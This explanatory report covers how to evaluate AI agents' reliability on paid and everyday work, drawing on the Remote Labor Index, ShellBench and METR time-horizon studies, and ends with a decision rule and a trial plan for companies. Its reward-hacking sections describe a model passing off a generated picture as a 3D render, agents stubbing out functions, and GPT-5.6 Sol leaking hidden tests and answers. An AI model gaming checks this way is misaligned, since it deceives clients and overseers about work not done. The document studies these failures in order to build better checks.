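In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Other reports from that time give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, *AISN #76*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* offers an explanation. The evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22.

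These numbers are consistent. Thirty-five successes in 218 projects is 16.1%, and 35 in 240 is 14.6%. According to the newsletter's title, the restrictions on Fable 5 had been lifted, so the evaluators may then have run the remaining 22 projects and accepted three of them. That would make 38 of 240, or 15.8%, but this is an inference from arithmetic. The July version of the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also gives 15.80, but it has no note about 218 projects, so it doesn't confirm The Decoder's report. The difference is too small to matter in practice, since sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way.

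The agents also had more resources in July than at launch. The first agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, a second agent to criticise its work, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The published results don't separate the effect of better models from that of this setup. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in model fees, more than the average professional charged. The actual cost was probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most projects wouldn't exhaust.

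The newest scores come from the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, as reported by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was in first place, a day after Anthropic announced it in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Automation rate, November 2026 | Projects, by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
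| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | 17.1% | 41 |

Opus 5.5 and Astra are one project apart, which is effectively a tie. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance. It is less clear where its gains came from, because Welingelichte Kringen lists the same kinds of work as easiest for AI that Scale did at launch.

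The Center for AI Safety said in November that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Past scores fit that pace, but one more doubling would bring the score to about 83% and a second would exceed 100%, so the trend has to slow soon.

Mazeika and colleagues expected human evaluators to need more time, and to disagree more, as agents' work improved. Higher scores also mean more accepted deliveries to audit. Auditing all of them meant six audits for Manus and would mean 99 for Fable 5.2.

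The index doesn't represent all remote work. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which may be harder for agents. It also leaves out most content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this exclusion lowers the scores. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks in the RLI and two similar tests are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

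Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own recurring work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% on a detailed scoring list. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including those two, in which none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An agent can therefore get most of a task right and still produce work its employer would not accept.

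### Long projects were not harder for agents

In July, the agents' success rate was no lower on tasks that had taken the professional longer. The Center for AI Safety describes the relationship as flat to slightly rising, so it doesn't report time horizons for the index.

In the RLI, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not yet transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick for a professional. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, two leading agents completed over 20% of the shortest tasks and none of the longest. That test requires an agent to keep track of many details across applications, and it has more chances to lose track of one in a longer task.

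This means people shouldn't check an agent's work less carefully just because a person could have done the job quickly. If the lamp company asks for a change to an advertisement's sound that would take a person two minutes, somebody still has to listen to the result.

### A picture in place of a render

One RLI project asks for a dimensioned floor plan, several furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. The client supplies a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The accompanying 3D model was malformed and had no surface materials.

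The picture is a valid image, so it would pass format validation, and it would also pass inspection by anyone who looked only at pictures. The Center for AI Safety points out that a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry to catch the substitution. Here, opening the model is enough, because it plainly isn't the room in the picture.

A less obvious substitution needs a closer comparison, which the harness can automate:

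1. The brief requires the agent to save the camera for each render in the 3D file.
2. The harness opens the delivered file and renders the scene again from that camera.
3. A program compares the outlines in the new render with those in the delivered picture.
4. If a wall, window or basin appears in only one of them, the harness rejects the picture.

It is better to compare outlines than individual pixels, because lighting and image noise can differ between two genuine renders of the same model. The check raises false alarms if the agent retouched a real render, so the brief should say whether retouching is acceptable. The check also misses errors in the model itself, such as a wall in the wrong place, so someone has to compare the model with the client's measurements as well.

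The Center for AI Safety calls the picture faked. Its account doesn't show whether the agent was trying to mislead the client or treated a generated picture as an acceptable render. Either way, the client can't take dimensions from the picture or change the tiles in it.

Another project shows the limits of inspecting renders. The client wanted a 3D model and renders of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, a pointed oval. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but on closer examination the prongs holding the stone had a crude, rounded design. A jeweller would probably notice this much sooner than someone who only checks that the stone has the right shape.

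### Worker and critic

In a worker-critic loop, one agent does the task and another looks for faults in the result. In the July tests, the critic opened the delivered files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revised until the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety introduced the loop because workers tend to overrate their own output. It says the loop improves results but doesn't publish scores with and without it.

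The bathroom project suggests that a critic can miss a lot. If GPT-5.5's run used the same loop, either the critic accepted the malformed model or the worker failed to repair it within the budget.

More rounds won't help with a fault that the critic can't detect. Suppose a delivery has ten faults, the critic is able to detect seven of them, and it finds each of those with a probability of 60% per round. If the worker repairs everything the critic finds and adds no new faults, the expected number left after *r* rounds is

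3 + 7 × 0.4ʳ

In this invented example, 5.8 faults remain after one round, 4.1 after two and 3.4 after three, and the number never falls below three. The same pattern may partly explain why the Blender agents built by Gao and Juluri stopped improving after about three rounds. To remove the last three faults, the builder has to give the critic a new ability, such as a tool that measures gaps between parts.

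A critic also needs to work from evidence. If it reads the worker's message that "all renders come from the final model", it may accept the claim without checking. It is safer to give the critic the brief and the files but not the worker's explanations, and to require a measurement or screenshot with every verdict. This makes each round slower and more expensive. The critic will also occasionally complain about something the user agreed to during the job, so the brief has to include any changes the user made.

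### An automated judge that accepted too much

Human judges need roughly 90 to 140 hours to score one agent on the RLI, at 11.4 minutes per evaluation and two or three evaluations per project. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an agent that opens both the AI's and the professional's work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's.

The judge needed a threshold for how good a delivery had to be. The researchers chose one that made its overall acceptance rate match the 3.3% that people had given four earlier models. They then applied the same threshold to two newer models:

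| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The close match in the first row isn't evidence of accuracy, because the researchers tuned the threshold to produce it. The judge could also match the total while accepting different deliveries than people do.

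If the percentages refer to all 240 projects, the judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliveries and people accepted 15. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15 that people accepted, the other 28, or 65%, were not good enough. If a company relied on this judge to approve work, most of what it sent to clients would not be good enough, and the company would not know.

The judge did rank the models well. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means an identical order. But Spearman correlation depends only on order, so a judge that tripled every human score would still get 1. The test also involved only a handful of models, with a large gap between the older and newer ones, which makes ranking easier. It is therefore weak evidence that the judge could choose between two versions of the same agent that differ by one or two points.

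The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the difficulty of the task. Judging a 3D project properly requires operating professional software, one of the things agents are worst at, so the judge has much the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. That is plausible, and it would also explain why the judge did worse on newer models. The judge can easily reject a broken file from an older model, but it has to open Blender to assess a newer model's attractive picture of a bathroom. OpenAI found a smaller gap on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, where an automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

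A builder can still use such a judge as a first filter. If people check only the 43 deliveries the judge accepts, instead of all 240, they have 82% less work. They will miss any good work the judge rejected, so they should also check a random sample of the rejections.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying a test or score without doing the task it was meant to measure. Submitting a generated picture as a render is one example, if the only check is to look at the picture. The agents that replaced faulty functions with empty stubs during the Bun port did much the same thing, satisfying the compiler without fixing the functions. The Center for AI Safety reports in its newsletter that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

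A weak check can produce this result without any intention to cheat, because it selects for whatever passes. Suppose an agent builds a real 3D model in 95% of its attempts and substitutes a generated picture in the other 5%. Good modelling is hard, so only 30% of the real models pass the check. Generated pictures are easy to make attractive, so 90% of them pass. Of everything that passes, the share of substitutes is

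(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

The check has nearly tripled the share of substitutes in the work that reaches the client. Letting an agent retry until its work passes has the same effect.

The effect is much larger if a developer uses the same check as a reward in training, because training makes the methods that passed more common in the next round. If *s* is the share of attempts that use a substitute, a simple model of one round is

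*s*′ = 0.9*s* / (0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*))

Repeating this gives:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use a substitute | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass with a real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33% | 29% |
| 1 | 14% | 38% | 26% |
| 2 | 32% | 49% | 20% |
| 3 | 59% | 65% | 12% |
| 4 | 81% | 79% | 6% |

After four rounds the pass rate has more than doubled, so a developer who looked only at that number would see steady progress. Over the same rounds, the share of attempts that produce usable work has fallen by four fifths. These numbers are invented, and in real training the agent would probably also get better at modelling.

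Using the check in training also makes it much less useful afterwards. Before training, a pass was some evidence of a good model, because most of the work that passed was real. In this example, after four rounds, more than nine in ten of the models that pass are substitutes, so a client who runs the same check on delivery learns almost nothing from a pass.

Hong and colleagues mention a milder form of the problem, in which developers train models to do well on a particular benchmark. The RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private to make this harder. A check can also be too lenient without such training. The RLI's automated judge is too lenient, though nothing suggests that anyone trained a model against it.

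Most people who build agents don't train models, but they do choose between sets of instructions. If a builder tries 20 sets and keeps the one that an automated critic scores highest, it may just be the one whose output the critic overrates most. If the critic's scores rise over time while human ratings of a random sample stay flat, this is probably happening.

The best remedy is to make the check measure the task more directly, as the fresh render does for the bathroom, but this only closes gaps that somebody has noticed. An agent trained against a fresh render from one camera could learn to model only the side of the lamp that faces the camera. The builder should therefore keep at least one check whose results the agent never receives as feedback and the builder never uses to choose between versions. For instance, a person can measure a few random parts or render the model from an angle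 that the agent doesn't know in advance. This rule is hard to stick to, because a builder will want to give the agent any check that finds real faults.

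## Deciding whether the agent is reliable enough to use

Checking one lamp design shows whether that design is good. Before giving the agent a hundred more jobs, the company also needs to know how often the agent will be right, how often someone will notice when it's wrong, and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a job has *n* steps, it succeeds only if every step is right, and each step is right with probability *q*, whatever happens in the others. The job then succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% each, that is

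0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so an agent that rarely makes a mistake still fails most of its jobs. Now suppose that checks catch and repair 80% of the errors as they happen. Only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and the job succeeds with probability

(1 − 0.01 × 0.2)¹⁰⁰ = 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

A better model that made half as many errors, with no checks, would reach only 61%.

Real steps aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It is too pessimistic if errors cluster in certain jobs. Suppose half the company's jobs are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average per step is still 99%, but the agent completes 90% of the easy jobs and 15% of the hard ones, or about 53% overall. The formula can also be too pessimistic if the agent notices a mistake and fixes it later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the progress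 on long tasks to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

The formula overestimates reliability if *q* comes from testing steps one at a time, because the same step can be harder in the middle of a long job, when the context is full and an earlier step has left a faulty file. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Checks can also repeat the agent's mistakes, for example when the agent misreads a drawing and then checks its model against the wrong number.

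When every step of a job must succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each step. It therefore falls as the job gets longer, which is why long jobs need checks along the way. Measuring how often an agent finishes a job requires running whole jobs.

### One success in several attempts, or success every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

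pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 34% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

Pass@k is the right measure when extra attempts are easy to make and someone can recognise a good one. The lamp company can ask for three versions of a leaflet cover and throw two away, and a programmer with a thorough test suite can keep whichever version passes. A high pass@k is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

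Pass^k matters when every run has to be correct. If a warehouse orders parts from a stock report that the agent prepares each Monday, one wrong report in three weeks means the warehouse orders the wrong parts. Similarly, a customer who is refunded the wrong amount doesn't benefit from two other attempts that would have been right.

A reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. The model's average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it never got the other questions right, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

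### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tested how consistently agents do everyday tasks. The researchers grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by topic, and developers built 100 tasks from the common kinds. In one, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page lists one candidate as open, but according to an email, it is hosting a private event that evening. The typical workspace contains 188 files, many of them irrelevant or out of date, and some workspaces include phishing emails.

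Koc and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 tasks in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, and repeated each run three times under identical conditions. One model didn't run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs. A language model graded 90 of the tasks against a list of criteria, and code tests graded the other ten. More than half the criteria on the list concern safety, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

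| Model | Single attempts that passed | Passed all three attempts | Best harness | Worst harness | Runs that failed a safety criterion | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 65.3% | 55.4% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 63.7% | 54.1% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
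| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 56.0% | 38.1% | 14.4% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 49.3% | 45.1% | 16.2% | $0.32 |

(The harness columns give single-attempt pass rates, and the costs are estimates from list prices.)

Even the best model failed over a third of its attempts, and about 56% of all runs didn't pass. Muse Wonder Full scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on single attempts, but Opus 5.5 passed all three attempts more often, so it may be the better choice for a recurring job.

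The results also show that repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. If they were independent, Astra's 62.5% success rate per attempt would give a pass@3 of 95% and a pass^3 of 24%. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%, because Astra tended to get the same tasks right, or wrong, every time. These figures imply that after one failed attempt, two more produced a success only about a third of the time, while after two successes, the third attempt succeeded about 91% of the time. Retrying is therefore less useful than independence would suggest, and a few successful runs of a particular task are better evidence about that task than the overall score.

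### What the ShellBench scores count as failure

A run could fail and still give a useful answer. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right place, but only 152 passed, mostly because the answer also had to name the files that supported it. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. A missing file name might matter more to someone who has to defend a budget than to someone who wants a place to eat.

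The safety figures also need careful reading, because a run that produced nothing counted as unsafe. Overall, 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. In one task, 40.3% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another, 79.5% failed to make sure that someone would collect a child from school, but this includes answers that didn't mention the pickup.

The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, and it made mistakes too. People who reviewed a sample of its decisions agreed with 81 of the 84 passes it gave on safety criteria but only 10 of the 17 fails, so 15.7% may be too high.

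The figure still isn't reassuring, because an agent can do harm while completing a task. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. In a joint test for data leaks, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker involved, and none of the agents was both fully correct and fully safe in all 12.

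### How much the harness matters

Averaged over models, the five harnesses scored between 42.9% and 45.2%. Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation in scores to the model and 0.36% to the harness, with the rest coming from particular pairings of model and harness and from chance. But they included some very weak models, which makes the model's share look large. Among the five best models, the harness accounts for 16.5% of the variation.

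The effect on an individual model can also be much larger than the average. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its runs left no files for the grader to examine, so part of the drop may come from a poor fit between the model and the harness rather than from worse answers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code and at least 62.6% in every other harness.

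Harnesses also differ in cost. The average run cost $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw, although their average pass rates were nearly identical. At these prices, 100 attempts with Astra cost about $91 more than 100 with Sol and produce about one more success.

These results apply to the versions tested. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, says the researchers didn't test the harnesses inside consumer products such as Muse. A company that buys such a product should test the product itself, because the same model may do better or worse in that product's harness.

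### Time horizons

ShellBench measures how often agents succeed at a fixed set of tasks, whereas METR estimates their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon isn't how long the agent can run. An agent with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes, or fail at it after two days.

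Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. People do the tasks so that METR knows how long each one takes, and each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can take the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

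Suppose *h* is ten hours and *b* is 1. The agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% only on tasks of two and a half hours or less. For 99%, the same curve gives six minutes, though it shouldn't be trusted that far from its midpoint. Headlines usually give the 50% horizon. A company that can't redo half its jobs should use the 80% horizon instead, but even that is too long for work that nobody will check.

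Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) warned in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. At that ratio, a ten-hour horizon in programming would correspond to 6 to 15 minutes of operating a computer by sight. Agents have since become better at using screens, so the gap may be smaller now. METR also said that horizon estimates are usually uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for the newest models, so a 20% longer horizon is little reason to prefer one model over another.

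### From 11 to over 270 hours for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

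METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because a long horizon is estimated from only a few long tasks. If the model passes nearly all of them, the curve has hardly begun to fall where the data ends, and its 50% point is far beyond the longest task METR has timed. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit of 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time work, mostly reflects a lack of data.

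Each treatment also answers a different question. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. For someone who needs the work done, a result obtained by cheating is a failure, which makes 11.3 hours the most relevant of the three. METR doesn't regard any of them as robust. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might cheat more or less in another company's harness. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

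### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

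Figures from real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do on real research, because test designers favour tasks with clear-cut answers.

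The comparison supports Naam's caution, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. OpenAI used different tasks, estimated their length and the success rates, and counted only work that agents completed on their own. Its breakdown by kind of work is probably more useful to a builder. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, so even within one company, a single success rate would have been badly wrong for most of these jobs.

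### What tests of paid work leave out

Tests built from paid work are closer to what a company needs. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed three such tests: the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GDPval, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. In all three, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. The tests therefore don't measure whether an agent can find out what a real client wants by asking questions, showing drafts and adjusting when the client changes their mind.

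The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also supply the necessary files and little else. At the lamp company, the supplier's drawing might be in a folder with four older versions and a drawing of another lamp. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files, and Brand and Burnham think this probably makes it more realistic, although they can't say how closely the clutter resembles a real office's. None of the three includes a business's policies, strategy or earlier decisions. An agent could write an otherwise excellent product description that promises a five-year guarantee when the company offers a two-year one.

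A newer test includes some of this mess. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through long projects with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time but since superseded, met every requirement in only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources, and a reviewer is much less likely to notice these omissions.

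Some omissions make agents look worse than they are. Brand and Burnham note that one Remote Labor Index setup ran on Linux, where agents couldn't use Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360 and had to use less capable software. APEX-Agents gave agents 79 tools, many of which only wrapped Python packages that the models could probably have used directly. A low score may reflect a poor harness, and a company with a better one could get better results.

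Brand and Burnham expect that, as scores rise, people will spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. A company that counts only the hours an agent saves will miss the hours its staff spend checking the agent's work.

### A decision rule

A success rate alone doesn't determine whether an agent is worth using. One simple rule is to calculate the average net value of giving it a job:

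net value = *pV* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *C*

- *p* is the probability that the agent does the job correctly.
- *V* is the value of a correct result.
- *d* is the share of failures that the checks catch before they do harm.
- *L* is the loss from a failure that nobody catches.
- *C* is the cost of the attempt, including the model, the checks and people's time.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that *p* is 0.8, a correct result is worth $100, an uncaught failure costs $1,000 and each attempt costs $20. If the checks catch 90% of failures, the net value is

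0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 20 = +$40

If they catch only half, it is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = −$40

The agent is equally good in both cases. It breaks even when the checks catch 70% of failures.

A model that succeeds more often can be worth less. If a newer model raises *p* to 0.85 but its mistakes are harder to spot, so that *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the net value drops from $40 to $5. The errors in AA-Briefcase suggest this could happen in practice.

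The company should apply the rule to each kind of job separately, because a single average would hide the differences between them. Success rates in OpenAI's breakdown range from 25% to 79%. With *d* at 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, the 79% rate gives +$38 and the 25% rate gives −$70.

The rule leaves some things out. It counts a caught failure as zero, although someone may have to redo the work, and it ignores the loss from rejecting good work by mistake. More checking usually raises both *d* and *C*. A positive result doesn't justify using the agent if a person or a fixed program would do the job at a higher net value. Because the rule uses averages, the result can be positive even when one uncaught failure could bankrupt a small company. That company should first limit the agent's access so that such a loss can't happen.

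### A trial on one's own tasks

No public benchmark can supply *p* and *d* for the lamp company's own jobs, so it has to estimate them. Epoch's trials on its own work, where Hong found that no model met the standard for employees, are a good precedent. A small company could run a simpler version:

1. Choose about 50 past jobs at random from the kind of work it wants to hand over, including the awkward ones.
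2. Write down, before any run, what counts as correct and which mistakes would be serious.
3. Run each job three times on copies of the files, with the same model, harness, settings and permissions that the company plans to use, and with nothing sent to customers.
4. Apply the normal checks, then have someone who knows the work grade every result without seeing what the checks concluded.
5. Calculate *p*, *d* and *C* for each kind of job, and count how many jobs succeeded all three times.

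The grader should see the original files as well as the agent's answer, because a wrong answer can look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen them. Setting the required net value in advance also helps, since people who have spent weeks on an agent will be tempted to explain away its failures.

Testing the agent on 50 jobs gives only a rough estimate of its reliability. If it gets 40 of them right on the first run, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Running each job two more times adds less information than testing 100 new jobs, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same ones. If the agent makes no serious mistakes in 50 jobs, the true rate of such mistakes could still be nearly 6%.

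The estimate of *d*, the share of failures that the checks catch, is even less certain because it is based only on the failures. If the checks catch nine of ten failures, the true share could plausibly be from 60% to 98%, and the agent in the illustration loses money if it is below 70%. The company can improve the estimate by planting faults in good work, such as a wrong wattage or a missing screw, and counting how many the checks find. Planted faults are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the result is best treated as an upper limit.

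If the trial goes well, the company can give the agent a small share of its real jobs, starting with those where a mistake is cheap to correct. Someone should keep grading a random sample of the work that passed the checks, because any failures the checks missed would otherwise reach customers. The company should also repeat at least part of the trial whenever the model or the harness changes, and keep the old version available until the new one has passed.
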